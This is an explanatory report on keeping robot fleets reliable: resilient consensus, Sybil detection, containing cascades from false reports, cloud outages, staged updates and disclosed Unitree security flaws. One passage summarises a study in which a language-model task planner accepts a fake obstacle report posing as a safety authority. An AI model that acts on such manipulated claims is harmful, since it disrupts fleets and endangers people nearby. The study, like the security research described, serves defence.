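### Agreeing on a number by averaging

When there is no central planner to merge everything, robots can reach a common estimate by repeated averaging, which engineers call consensus. In each round, every robot sends its current value to its neighbours, meaning the robots it can reach directly, and replaces its own value with a weighted average of that value and those it receives. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, write this as

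*x*ᵢ[*t* + 1] = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ[*t*]

Here *x*ᵢ[*t*] is robot *i*'s value in round *t*. The sum covers robot *i* and its neighbours, and the weights *w*ᵢⱼ are positive and add up to 1. The simplest choice is equal weights.

In an invented example, three hospital carts measure the gap beside a parked bed at 80, 84 and 94 cm. The cart that measured 84 cm can exchange messages with both others, but they can't reach each other. In each round, every cart replaces its value with the average of its own value and those it receives. The values are 82, 86 and 89 cm after one round, and about 84, 85.7 and 87.5 cm after two. They eventually settle at about 85.7 cm, slightly below the 86 cm average of the original measurements, because the middle cart has more links and its measurement counts for more.

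A single robot that never changes its value can pull all the others toward that value. Suppose there are seven carts, all in contact with each other. Six measure the gap at 80, 82, 84, 86, 88 and 90 cm, and a fault makes the seventh report 120 cm in every round. The first round brings the six working carts to 90 cm. After that, each round moves them one seventh of the remaining distance to 120 cm, because the faulty cart's unchanging report is one of the seven values being averaged. After three rounds the working carts agree on 98 cm, and one that is 95 cm wide would try to drive through.

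### Discarding extreme values

LeBlanc and colleagues changed the averaging step so that a limited number of false values can't pull the team outside the range of its honest measurements. Their rule is called W-MSR, for Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced. The designer first chooses *F*, the number of bad robots that the team should tolerate. In every round, each robot then does the following:

1. It sorts the values it has received from its neighbours.
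2. It discards the *F* highest of those above its own value, or all of them if there are fewer than *F*. It does the same with the *F* lowest of those below its own value.
3. It averages the remaining values with its own.

With *F* = 1, the cart at 80 cm discards only the 120, because no value is below its own. It averages the six honest measurements and moves to 85. Each of the other five carts discards both 120 and 80, averages the rest, and moves to 86. The table compares the six working carts under both rules.

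| Round | Plain averaging | W-MSR with *F* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 80, 82, 84, 86, 88, 90 | 80, 82, 84, 86, 88, 90 |
| 1 | All at 90 | One at 85, five at 86 |
| 2 | All at 94.3 | One at 85.8, five at 86 |
| 10 | All at 112.5 | All at 86 |

The carts never need to find out which of them is faulty, or know anything about the network's layout beyond their own neighbours. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that if no robot has more than *F* bad neighbours, the working robots' values always stay between the lowest and highest values that working robots had at the start, whatever the network's layout.

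The guarantee is only that the agreed value will fall within the range of the honest measurements. The six carts settle at 86 although their average was 85, because five of them discarded the honest 80 along with the false 120. A bad robot can do more harm by sending a plausible value. LeBlanc and colleagues point out that in the network of 14 they simulated, it could still steer the agreement to any value within the honest range by starting at that value and never changing it. This is harmless if the honest measurements are close together, but less so if they range from 80 to 110 cm.

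*F* also has to be large enough. If two carts report 120 and *F* is still 1, each working cart discards one of the false values and averages in the other, and the team drifts to 120 again. A shared fault is the easiest way for the number of faulty carts to exceed *F*. If one software update makes six of the seven carts overestimate the gap by 20 cm, the rule treats the only correct cart as the outlier. Makers can apply similar rules to learned updates in fleet learning, but those rules have the same problem.

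### How many links the rule needs

Discarding values can also stop a healthy team from agreeing. LeBlanc and colleagues describe eight working robots in two groups of four. Each robot is in contact with the other three in its group and with exactly two in the other group. One would have to remove five robots to split this network, so it is well linked by the usual measure, connectivity. But if one group starts at 80, the other starts at 90 and *F* is 2, every robot discards both values from the other group, and the groups stay at 80 and 90 forever.

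What the rule needs is enough direct links from outside into any group that might otherwise ignore the rest. LeBlanc and colleagues call this property robustness and define it in two strengths:

- A network is *r*-robust if, for every two non-empty groups of robots with no members in common, at least one group contains a robot with at least *r* neighbours outside its own group.
- A network is (*r*, *s*)-robust if, for every two such groups, every robot in at least one of the groups has *r* or more neighbours outside it, or the two groups together contain at least *s* robots with *r* or more neighbours outside their own group.

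The stronger version is necessary because the one robot with enough outside links might itself be the bad one.

The exact condition depends on where the bad robots are. "*F* in total" means that the whole fleet contains at most *F* of them. "*F* per neighbourhood" means that no working robot has more than *F* bad neighbours, so a large fleet may contain many more than *F* in total. The condition also depends on whether a bad robot has to send everyone the same value, as in a radio broadcast, or can send different values in separate messages. A Byzantine robot, which may report anything because it is broken or someone hostile controls it, can send different values if the network allows it.

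| Bad robots | Same value to everyone | Different values to different robots |
|---|---|---|
| At most *F* in total | W-MSR works if and only if the network is (*F* + 1, *F* + 1)-robust | W-MSR works if and only if the network without the bad robots is (*F* + 1)-robust |
| At most *F* in any working robot's neighbourhood | (2*F* + 1)-robust is enough; (*F* + 1)-robust is the minimum | W-MSR works if and only if the network without the bad robots is (*F* + 1)-robust |

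In the lower left cell, some networks that meet the minimum condition but not the sufficient one work, and others fail. For every *F*, LeBlanc and colleagues construct a 2*F*-robust network that fails.

The seven carts easily pass this test. A network of *n* robots can be at most *n*/2-robust, rounded up, and it reaches this limit when every robot is in contact with every other. The carts' network is therefore 4-robust, and also (4, 4)-robust, so with *F* = 3 it could tolerate three carts that broadcast false values. If bad carts can send different values to different neighbours, the network can tolerate only two.

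Larger fleets don't need to link every pair. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that a network stays (*r*, *s*)-robust if each new robot receives values from at least *r* + *s* − 1 existing ones. To tolerate two bad carts in total, a hospital could start with five carts all linked to one another and link each new cart to any five existing ones. A fleet of 40 would then need 185 links instead of the 780 needed to connect every pair. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) looks for networks that reach the highest possible robustness with the fewest links.

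A network that has grown without such a plan is much harder to check, because the definition covers every pair of separate groups of robots. There are 966 such pairs for seven robots and about six billion billion for 40. In 2013, LeBlanc and colleagues knew of no efficient way to test an arbitrary network.

Robots that move also lose and regain links, but the rule still works if the network is robust enough in some rounds and the time between those rounds has a fixed limit. In one simulation, LeBlanc and colleagues removed about half of the links in nine rounds out of ten, and the network still reached agreement, though it took longer.

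Methods that use more information can work with fewer links. If the network's connectivity is at least 2*F* + 1, robots that know its whole layout can agree despite *F* bad members that broadcast their values, though the calculations are heavy. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) describes the stricter condition for W-MSR as a trade-off for being easy to compute. *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (2022) develops a version of W-MSR in which robots also use values relayed by others over several links, so a cart can use reports from beyond its own radio range.

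### False identities and radio fingerprints

All of these limits assume that each identity belongs to a different robot, so they fail if one machine can pass itself off as many. In a Sybil attack, a single device creates many identities and votes with each one, which lets one robot with ten identities defeat a fleet that tolerates only two bad robots.

Radio signals can reveal this, because a machine using ten names sends all its messages from the same place. *Guaranteeing Spoof-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks* (Gil, Kumar and colleagues, 2015) describes a method that uses reflections from walls and furniture, which give the signal from each place a characteristic pattern of directions and strengths. The receiving robot records the signal while turning on the spot, so ordinary Wi-Fi equipment can replace a large array of antennas. It then calculates a confidence value between 0 and 1 for each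 sender, which falls towards 0 if the signal doesn't come from the position the sender reports or if its pattern matches another sender's. A sender can't disguise itself by changing its transmission power, because the method compares the signal at two antennas and the change cancels out.

Gil and colleagues tested this indoors with two flying robots that served ten ground robots. The flying robots had to position themselves close to the ground robots, so an attacker could mislead them by faking many ground robots in one corner. The system detected over 96% of the false identities. Even when more than three quarters of the apparent ground robots were fake, the flying robots ended up on average 3 cm from their best positions. The researchers assumed that only the ground robots could be hostile and that each attacker had a single antenna.

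*On the Impacts of Redundancy, Diversity, and Trust* (2020) objects that radio signals always contain noise, so a check based on them can give only a probabilistic guarantee. It argues that digital signatures can give a certain guarantee, because copies of a robot's identity would all carry the same signature and could count as one robot. *Lightweight Sybil-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks by Multipath Manipulation* (2019) criticises earlier radio methods for needing bulky sets of antennas and proposes giving each robot small tags that reflect incoming signals one after another. For a household with three known robots, a list of registered devices is simpler than either method. Radio fingerprints seem more useful on a pavement, where a delivery robot meets machines that its owner has not registered.

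### Trust in place of links

Radio checks can also reduce the number of links a team needs. In *Characterizing Trust and Resilience in Distributed Consensus for Cyberphysical Systems* (Yemini, Nedić and colleagues, 2021), each robot gives every message it receives a trust value between 0 and 1. A value above one half suggests an honest sender, though any single value may be wrong. At first the robots only observe each other. They then average their data with data from robots that have appeared trustworthy so far, and keep updating their judgement of which ones to trust.

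Without evidence of which robots to trust, agreement is certain only if the bad robots number less than half of the network's connectivity. Yemini and colleagues prove that trust values let the honest robots agree even above this limit, and that the bad robots' effect on the result shrinks exponentially with the length of the observation period. Simulations support the proofs, but the proofs require trust values to be available and informative on average, which is a strong assumption in practice.

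Waiting helps because the majority of several checks can be more reliable than a single check. If each check is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of 11 checks is wrong only about 1.2% of the time. As with the three robots and the wet floor, the benefit depends on that independence. If a metal fridge distorts every signal from the kitchen in the same way, later checks add no information beyond the first.

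A radio fingerprint also can't show whether a report is true. A registered humanoid with one body and one signal can still mistake sunlight for water. In *How Physicality Enables Trust*, Gil, Yemini and colleagues (2023) argue more generally that proof of a robot's identity doesn't make it trustworthy, and that its behaviour should count as well. They add that there is still no common method for calculating how much an attack on a network will worsen the team's work.

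Robots can gather some of this evidence about behaviour themselves, because they share a physical space. If a cart reports that a corridor is blocked and another drives through it a minute later, the fleet manager can lower its confidence in the first cart or at least inspect its sensors. The second observation has to be recent and should, if possible, come from a different kind of sensor. Checking takes time, so it is best reserved for reports that would trigger an expensive or disruptive response. Messages written by language models need further checks, because methods that discard the highest and lowest values don't work on sentences.

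### Making false reports expensive

Another approach lets every robot report but charges for each report. Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo tested this in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (2023), with up to 24 small wheeled robots on a floor of black and white tiles. The robots had to estimate the share of white tiles, which was 25%, and could exchange data only within 10 cm of each other. Each robot kept a copy of a blockchain, a shared record that gains a new entry only if a majority of approved members accepts it.

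A robot paid 40 tokens to submit an estimate. A program on the blockchain collected a batch of estimates, rejected those too far from the team's current value and averaged the rest. Robots whose estimates it accepted got their tokens back, plus an equal share of the tokens the others lost. In an example from the paper, the program accepts estimates from 13 of 16 robots, and each of the 13 earns about 9 extra tokens. All robots also received a basic income, but at ever longer intervals, so those that kept sending bad estimates soon couldn't afford to send any.

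In tests with 24 real robots, the median error was 0.6 percentage points when all the robots were honest and stayed below 2.2 points when nine of them (37.5%) always reported 0% white tiles. A plain average with nine such robots would be off by about nine points. In simulations with up to 120 robots, a quarter of them bad, the median error stayed below three points. The results come from five runs per setting with real robots and 20 in simulation.

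The experiments also show that robots can reach agreement even when few of them are in contact at any one moment. In the sparsest team, eight robots in a 3.6-square-metre arena, a robot was usually out of contact with all the others. The record still spread through chance meetings, although agreement took longer. After ten hours with 120 simulated robots, the record took up only 73.6 MB, which even a cheap robot can store.

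But the task was so easy that a single robot could have counted the tiles, and Strobel and colleagues acknowledge that smarter bad robots could get around the system's deliberately simple rules. The system could also be unfair to honest robots. In one simulated run, two of them sent inaccurate estimates before they had seen much of the floor, and earned far fewer tokens than the others for the rest of the run.

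Membership was fixed from the start, so nobody could join under several names. No blockchain of this kind remains reliable once more than half of its members are bad. New entries were at least 15 seconds apart, which is fast enough for a shared map of parked beds but too slow for deciding which cart goes through a door first.

### Three robots in a flat

If the vacuum, the mop and the humanoid are all in contact, their network is (2, 2)-robust. In theory, this is exactly what W-MSR needs to tolerate one bad robot (*F* = 1) that has to send everyone the same value. Suppose the vacuum measures a doorway at 78 cm, the mop measures it at 82 cm, and the humanoid always reports 110 cm. The vacuum discards 110 and moves towards the mop's value. The mop discards both 78 and 110 and keeps its own value, so the two come to agree on 82 cm.

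The protection disappears if the humanoid can send different values to the other two, such as 60 cm to the vacuum and 100 cm to the mop. Each then discards the humanoid's value and the other honest robot's value as the extremes and keeps its own, so they stay at 78 and 82 cm permanently. A fourth robot would solve this, as would a broadcast that both receive directly. Household robots that communicate through a vendor cloud don't have such a broadcast, and the server could also send each robot a different value.

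Yes-or-no reports are harder to combine. If dry counts as 0 and wet as 1, two honest robots that agree will outvote a bad one. But if the honest robots disagree, the permitted range runs from 0 to 1 and the bad robot decides the outcome. The blockchain experiments offer little guidance for a team of three, since the smallest experiment had eight robots.

A more basic problem is that the three machines rarely measure the same thing. In the invented flat, only the humanoid's camera detected the puddle, so three matching votes would be one observation counted three times. Until a second robot has checked the floor with its own sensor, the vacuum should stay out of the kitchen, the mop should wait, and the map should list the puddle as an unconfirmed report from the humanoid.

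## Keeping one mistake or outage from spreading through the fleet

Even when the puddle is listed as unconfirmed, the robots have to decide what to do until one of them has checked it. If they all change their plans at once and the report is wrong, the mistake has already spread to the whole fleet. Robots that share a plan have to make room for each other's detours. Robots that share a server all lose it at the same moment, and robots that run the same software have the same faults. The main evidence on shared plans is one simulation. The evidence on shared servers comes from confirmed outages of household devices and, as a comparison from road vehicles, of robotaxis. The case for caution with software updates is based mostly on arithmetic.

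### How one false report delays three carts

In an invented example, three hospital carts book their routes in a shared reservation table. Cart A will take the north corridor. Cart B will go through a narrow passage in the south corridor and then use the lift. Cart C will come from another ward and reach the lift at step 10, just after B leaves.

The planner then receives a false report that a bed is blocking the north corridor. It replans the carts' routes in the order A, B, C. A's new route goes through the south passage and takes four steps longer. B has to wait until A leaves the passage, and C has to wait until B leaves the lift.

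| Cart | Original plan | Plan after the false report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | North corridor | South passage in steps 4–6 | 4 steps |
| B | South passage in steps 4–6, lift in steps 7–9 | South passage in steps 7–9, lift in steps 10–12 | 3 steps |
| C | Lift in steps 10–12 | Lift in steps 13–15 | 3 steps |

Neither B nor C was due to use the north corridor, and C's route doesn't meet A's. The delay reached C through B's booking. If the planner had kept B's and C's bookings and fitted A around them, A would have arrived seven steps late and the other two on time.

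### Inspect, detour or carry on

Bin Khalid and Min (2026), in *Containing Behavioral Cascades from Manipulated Claims in LLM-Powered Multi-Robot Systems*, call this kind of spread a behavioural cascade and propose a way to limit it. In their simulated warehouse, a language model assigns jobs and receives messages from outside. They assume the model has already accepted a false obstacle report that appears to come from a safety authority, and they study only what happens next.

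Their method, Verify-Adapt-Hold, treats the reported obstacles as provisional and never writes them into the trusted map. A separate verification module, also a language model, gives each robot one of three roles:

- **Verify:** the robot drives to a point from which it can see the reported obstacle.
- **Adapt:** the robot continues its job but takes a detour around the reported obstacle.
- **Hold:** the robot continues on its existing route. Despite the name, it doesn't stand still.

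The method first groups neighbouring reported cells into clusters. Any cluster on a robot's remaining route gets its own inspector immediately, and the other clusters wait. For each robot that isn't inspecting, the module compares *K*, the number of steps before the robot would reach an unchecked cell, with *T*, the longest time any inspector needs to reach its viewing point. The robot can hold if it would arrive after the inspection, but has to adapt if it would arrive earlier. If its route misses all the reported cells, *K* is infinite and the robot holds.

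In the hospital example, suppose A would reach the reported bed at step 5, and C can see the spot by driving two steps off its route. *K* is 5 for A and infinite for B, while *T* is 2, so A and B both stay on their routes. C looks, finds the corridor empty and returns to its route, reaching the lift four steps late. The false report has delayed the robots by four steps in total instead of ten. If A had been only one step from the reported bed, it would have had to start a detour before C could check.

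The planner reserves routes for holding robots first and fits the inspections and detours around them. Any robot that happens to pass a reported cell and finds it free also counts as a witness. The planner then reopens the cell and recalculates the remaining routes, which can shorten a detour already under way. A robot that finishes an inspection returns to its own delivery. Clusters on no robot's route are not inspected until the deliveries are complete or an unchecked report makes a delivery impossible.

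### Results in the simulated warehouse

Bin Khalid and Min tested teams of 3, 6, 9 and 12 identical robots on a grid of 48 by 28 cells. Each robot collected an item from one of three stations and took it to its own drop-off point, and could see two cells in every direction. The false report arrived during the first fifth of the mission. It took four forms:

- Low impact: single obstacles on the routes of some or all robots.
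- High impact: a barrier two to five cells long on every robot's route.
- Mixed: single obstacles and barriers on some routes, plus obstacles on nobody's route.
- Kill: obstacles that sealed off one or more drop-off points.

The experiments compared the method with four others, in 15 runs for each team size and form of report. Naive Replan treats the report as true and sends every robot around the obstacles. Verify-Min sends as few inspectors as possible and halts the other robots until the inspection ends. Verify-All sends every robot to inspect. A rule-based version of Verify-Adapt-Hold assigns the roles once and never changes them.

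The main measure is the cascade containment ratio:

CCR = 1 − (extra distance with the method) / (extra distance with Naive Replan)

Extra distance is the distance the robots drove beyond what they would have driven with no false report. A ratio of 1 means that no robot drove any extra distance. A ratio of 0 means that the robots drove as much extra distance as if they had believed the report, and a negative ratio means that they drove even more.

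| Report | Method | 3 robots | 6 robots | 9 robots | 12 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low impact | Verify-Adapt-Hold | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Low impact | Verify-Min | −3.89 | −1.31 | −1.36 | −1.16 |
| High impact | Verify-Adapt-Hold | −0.65 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| High impact | Verify-Min | −5.49 | −1.25 | −0.50 | −0.05 |
| Mixed | Verify-Adapt-Hold | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Mixed | Verify-Min | −16.60 | −4.12 | −3.22 | −3.87 |

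Robots drove farther when they checked the report by any of the other methods than when they accepted it without checking. With three robots and a mixed report, Verify-Min added 17.6 times as much distance as Naive Replan. In an open warehouse, a trip to inspect a few cells can be much longer than a detour around them.

Verify-Adapt-Hold avoided at least 60% of the extra distance in all but one case. With three robots and a barrier on every route, it added 65% more distance than Naive Replan, because one robot had to go and look while the other two waited or took detours. This exception matters for homes, which are more likely to have three robots than twelve. If the detour around a floor reported as wet is short, a household fleet may do best to act on the report at first and check it when a robot next passes.

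When the false obstacles sealed off drop-off points, Naive Replan could not finish because it treated the report as true, which made some jobs impossible. There is therefore no ratio for these runs. Verify-Adapt-Hold was the fastest method with 3 and 12 robots. Verify-Min was faster than Verify-Adapt-Hold with 6 and 9 because it inspected the sealed points immediately, whereas Verify-Adapt-Hold waited until it was clear the remaining jobs couldn't be completed.

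The rule-based version drove about as far as Verify-Min but was the slowest method in almost every condition. Its inspectors and working robots never changed roles, and they got in each other's way in the corridors. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from changing roles as evidence arrives.

The scoring may slightly favour the full method, Verify-Adapt-Hold, because it counts distance only until the last delivery, and the method leaves unimportant inspections until afterwards. This mainly affects the mixed reports, the only ones that included obstacles on no robot's route. With 12 robots, the method eventually checked 98% of the cells in those reports, and the rest could no longer affect a delivery.

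A more serious limit is that every obstacle report in the tests was false. The simulation also gave the robots a correct map and error-free sensors. The results therefore don't show whether a holding robot would stop in time if the bed were really there and the inspector arrived late. Bin Khalid and Min used one warehouse layout and no real robots, and they list partly true reports, limited communication and mixed teams as future work.

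The same language model, gpt-oss-120b, both accepted the false report and assigned the inspectors. The verification module never receives the original message, but Bin Khalid and Min acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee correct assignments. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for software agents, warns that agents built on the same model tend to have the same blind spots. In a real fleet, a conventional program could check at least the distances and times.

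### Waiting for a robot that has failed

A robot can also delay others by sending nothing. If the vacuum waits for the message "kitchen mopped" and the mop has a flat battery, the vacuum may wait forever. *EmboTeam* (2026) describes a system in which robots record finished steps on a shared blackboard. If a robot's next step depends on an earlier one, it waits until that step appears there. A robot that runs into a problem first tries to solve it itself. If it can't, it posts the failure on the blackboard, and a timeout and an abort signal release the waiting robots.

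Choosing the timeout is a compromise. If the mop usually takes 10 minutes but sometimes 25, a limit of 12 minutes will often send the vacuum onto a wet floor. With a limit of two hours, the vacuum may sit idle all afternoon. If the vacuum does something harmless when the time runs out, such as cleaning another room, a badly chosen limit does little harm.

### Outages of shared servers

Robots with separate jobs and routes can still fail together if they depend on one server. On 9 September 2022, a fault at Amazon's cloud service cut Roomba vacuum owners off from their app, according to Gizmodo's *Roomba Users Unable to Access Device Features as Server Issues Shut Down* (2022). The vacuums still started when someone pressed the "Clean" button, but owners could no longer send them to particular rooms. One owner couldn't stop a vacuum because its child lock setting was in the app. iRobot then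 sent instructions for releasing the lock by hand.

A larger Amazon outage in October 2025 affected Ring doorbell cameras and Alexa speakers, as OPB's *Amazon cloud computing outage disrupts Snapchat, Ring and many other online services* (2025) reports. Amazon traced it to the system that converts web addresses into the numerical addresses computers use. BNN Bloomberg's *Smart bed company reveals new outage mode after AWS crash* (2025) quotes an owner whose Eight Sleep bed had set one side to 110 °F (43 °C) and would not turn it down. A robot that keeps following its last command during an outage can also do harm.

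Restarting a server can cause a second outage. In August 2026, a backlog of data requests overloaded the servers of Petlibro, a maker of automatic pet feeders and litter boxes. When the company restarted the service, so many devices reconnected at once that it failed again. Petlibro then repaired an underlying fault and restored the service in steps. Devices can help prevent such failures by each waiting a random time before reconnecting. If a hypothetical fleet of 100,000 robots reconnected within 10 seconds, the server would have to handle an average of 10,000 connections a second. Spreading them over half an hour would reduce that to about 56.

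Petlibro's feeders store their schedules locally, which should have protected the animals. *An update from York Wu, Petlibro founder and CEO* says that stored routines worked on the vast majority of devices, but Notebookcheck found numerous users who reported missed meals. Petlibro later explained that some models need the server to keep accurate time, so a feeder with the correct schedule could still have the wrong time. Owners also couldn't rely on the app to tell whether a pet had eaten, and Petlibro advised them to check the bowl or use a camera that didn't depend on its servers. Buyers who ask whether a robot works offline should therefore also ask whether its clock, map and records do.

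The parent company of Neato, a defunct maker of robot vacuums, permanently shut down its servers and left owners with what Gizmodo's *Neato Robot Vacuums Return to Dumb Mode After Company Cuts Cloud Services* calls manual mode. Vacuum Wars, an enthusiast site, says the start button still begins a full clean, but schedules, software updates and no-go zones no longer work. An owner who relied on a no-go zone to protect a fish tank now needs a physical barrier. For some other brands, Valetudo, free software described in *Cloud replacement for vacuum robots enabling local-only operation*, can control the vacuum without the maker's servers, although it may lack some of the maker's special features.

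### When every car asks for help

The shared resource may also be a team of people. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions successfully that day, but so many cars asked for confirmation that a backlog formed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that the blackout also disrupted mobile networks.

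Waymo writes that slow answers contributed to congestion "in some cases". The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, describes more serious disruption. It reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Robotaxis also held up firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout.

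Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. It declined to tell the city how many remote workers it has for each car. Suppose a team can answer 20 requests a minute and normally gets 10 (invented figures). If a blackout raises the number of requests to 50 a minute, the backlog grows by 30 a minute. After ten minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes another 15 minutes to reach the front. A hotel or hospital can do the same calculation for its robots by assuming that all of them call for help at once.

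### Releasing updates in stages

After the blackout, Waymo sent its whole fleet an update that gives the cars information about power cuts. A faulty update can reach every machine in a fleet just as quickly. The usual precaution is a staged release, in which the maker updates a small trial group and checks for problems before updating larger groups.

Suppose an update breaks a proportion *p* of robots at random. The probability that at least one robot fails in a trial group of *n* is

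1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an update breaks 2% of robots, a trial on 100 robots has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of revealing the fault, and breaks two robots on average. Releasing the update to 10,000 robots at once breaks about 200. Adding a second stage of 900 robots makes the fault almost certain to appear before the general release. If the second stage runs only when the first finds no fault, between four and five robots break on average.

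Catching rare faults requires larger trials. A fault that affects one robot in a thousand has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a trial of 100 robots. The maker would need to test about 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing it. Even if all 100 trial robots work perfectly, the fault rate could still be as high as 3%.

These figures assume that somebody recognises the fault. If 5% of robots report some problem every week anyway, a group of 100 will produce about five reports, and often three or seven, so two more from a new fault would hardly stand out. At the same rates, the group would need about 475 robots before the additional failures amounted to twice the normal random variation.

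The trial group also has to resemble the fleet. Employees' homes may have newer robots, faster internet and fewer thick carpets than customers' homes. If a fault affects only an older model that nobody in the group owns, the trial can't reveal it, however many robots take part. Some faults appear only after weeks, for example when a robot's storage fills up, so each stage needs enough time as well as enough robots.

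Fleet owners can add their own stage to a rollout. A hospital could update one cart in each ward and leave the others on the old version for a few days. This also protects methods that combine the carts' reports by discarding extreme values, because a bad update can't make most of the carts report wrong values at once. Each robot should also keep its previous software so that it can revert without help from the server. Urgent security fixes are a difficult exception, because the other robots stay vulnerable during the trial.

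### When stopping is unsafe

Whatever the cause of a failure, each robot needs a fallback state that it can reach without help and stay in without endangering anyone. For a vacuum in the middle of a room, this can mean stopping. But whether stopping is safe depends on where the robot is, as the robotaxis in San Francisco show. Something similar happened in Wuhan, China, in spring 2026. Reuters (2026) reports that at least 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in the road after what police called a "system failure". According to AP, one passenger saw a message on a screen saying that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. Police reported no injuries. The cause was still under investigation, so it isn't clear whether a server or the cars' own software failed.

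Indoor robots are slower and lighter, but they can also stop in the wrong place. The fallbacks in the table are suggestions, and no one has tested them as a set.

| Robot | Where stopping could do harm | Possible fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum | In a doorway or on a dark stair landing | Return to the dock with a map stored on the robot |
| Hospital cart | In a lift or in front of a fire door | Drive to the nearest marked parking bay |
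| Delivery robot | On a road crossing | Finish crossing, then wait at the edge of the pavement |
| Humanoid | In mid-step or with a hot pan in its hands | Put the load down, then sit or kneel |

The humanoid also needs enough battery left to keep its balance until it is sitting down.

It can also be dangerous for a robot to keep working after it loses its connection. Husqvarna's *Troubleshooting mobile connection issues in Automower® robotic lawn mowers* explains that a mower without a mobile connection normally keeps to its schedule, and that the owner can control it by Bluetooth from up to 30 metres away. But some models without a boundary wire receive corrections to their satellite position through the company's servers. These mowers stop when the connection fails, according to Husqvarna's *Why Automower® stops despite having battery capacity*. This seems sensible, since a mower that doesn't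 know its position could drive into a flower bed or onto a road.

After someone presses the stop button on a Husqvarna mower, only a person standing next to it can restart it, not the app or a smart-home service. But any linked user or service can pause the mower, and another can cancel the pause. Other household robots should also require an in-person restart after someone presses the stop button, because that person may have seen something the server has no record of, such as a child on the lawn.

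A fallback that is safe for one robot may fail if the whole fleet uses it. If 40 hospital carts all drive to the same parking bay, they will block the corridor leading to it. According to a lawyer's blog at Stanford CIS, some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so clearing the streets could require moving particular cars first. Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves. Hospital carts could store assignments to different parking bays in advance, along with a fixed order for leaving them. Ordering a whole fleet to stop requires the same arrangements.

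An owner can test much of this by switching off the router while the robots are working. The vacuum should still respond to its stop button, even with the child lock on, stay out of its no-go zones and find its dock. When the router comes back on, no robot should carry out a command from an hour earlier.

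## Securing the robots, their radios and the manufacturer's servers

An outsider may be able to give a robot orders through the short-range radio used to set it up, the manufacturer's servers, the messages on its local network or its software updates. Security researchers have found flaws in all four, mostly by buying a robot and testing it. Many of the robots they tested come from Unitree, a Chinese maker of humanoids and four-legged robots. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot-security company Alias Robotics, says in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* that this is because Unitree's robots are available and affordable. The number of flaws found in Unitree's robots is therefore a poor guide to how safe other makers' robots are.

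### One key for a whole product line

A new robot needs the owner's Wi-Fi password, which a phone usually sends over Bluetooth Low Energy, a short-range radio link. On 20 September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed UniPwn, a group of flaws in this step that affects Unitree's four-legged Go2 and B2 and its G1 and H1 humanoids. Unitree had encrypted the set-up messages, but every robot's software contained the same keys. The software could also run part of a message as a command instead of only storing it. Together, these flaws let anyone within Bluetooth range gain root access, meaning full control of the robot's software.

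With a shared key, buying one robot can be enough to get into all of them. Suppose, for illustration, that extracting a key from a robot takes a month. An attacker would need 100 months to control 100 robots with separate keys, but only one month to control any number of robots that share a key. With a shared key, the maker also can't cancel one stolen robot's access without locking out all the others. In this case attackers didn't need to extract the keys themselves, because Makris had published them on X in July 2025.

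Owning different models from the same maker doesn't reduce the risk of a shared flaw if they run the same software. The public record of the flaw, NIST's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), describes the four models as sharing firmware, the software built into a device. A hospital with Unitree humanoids at reception and Unitree robot dogs on patrol would have had the same flaw in both.

Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree in May 2025. They told IEEE Spectrum that the company stopped answering in July, so they published their findings while the flaws were still in the firmware. Nine days later, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. Publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers, but it also gives owners their first chance to protect themselves. Makris says he tried to privately warn the Nottinghamshire police in England, who were testing a Go2, but received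 no answer.

*The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, May 2026) describes an investigation by Benn Jordan that included running commands on a Unitree robot dog through its Wi-Fi set-up. This suggests that a published flaw can stay useful to attackers long after the maker has announced a fix. It doesn't prove that Unitree's fix failed, since a robot with old firmware would behave the same way.

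Makris and Finisterre also called UniPwn wormable, meaning that one compromised robot could take over others without any action by a user. An infected robot could look for Unitree robots within Bluetooth range and send them the same attack. Their published demonstration only rebooted a robot. *CVE-2025-35027*, the advisory from AHA!, the hackers' group that registered the flaw, rates its exploitation as "PoC" (proof of concept), which means that a working demonstration exists, not that anyone has used it in an attack.

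### A private key that the server gave away

On 27 August 2026, security researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed another way into the G1, called UniBLEed. He had spent about three months on the robot, according to *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026). He found two separate routes to root access on the computer that controls the robot's camera, speaker and motors.

One route, CVE-2026-76639, starts from the local network. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) lists three weaknesses behind it: a connection to the robot's internal messages that didn't check who was using it, a fixed key that any program on the robot could read, and an upload function that could put files in the wrong place. These weaknesses gave control of the robot only in combination.

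The other route, CVE-2026-76640, starts over Bluetooth. The robot was better protected here than in UniPwn, because changing its Wi-Fi settings required a key specific to that robot. But Unitree's cloud service gave this key to any valid account without checking whether the account's owner also owned the robot. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) explains that Laflamme could use the key to reach another flaw in the set-up software, which gave him root access.

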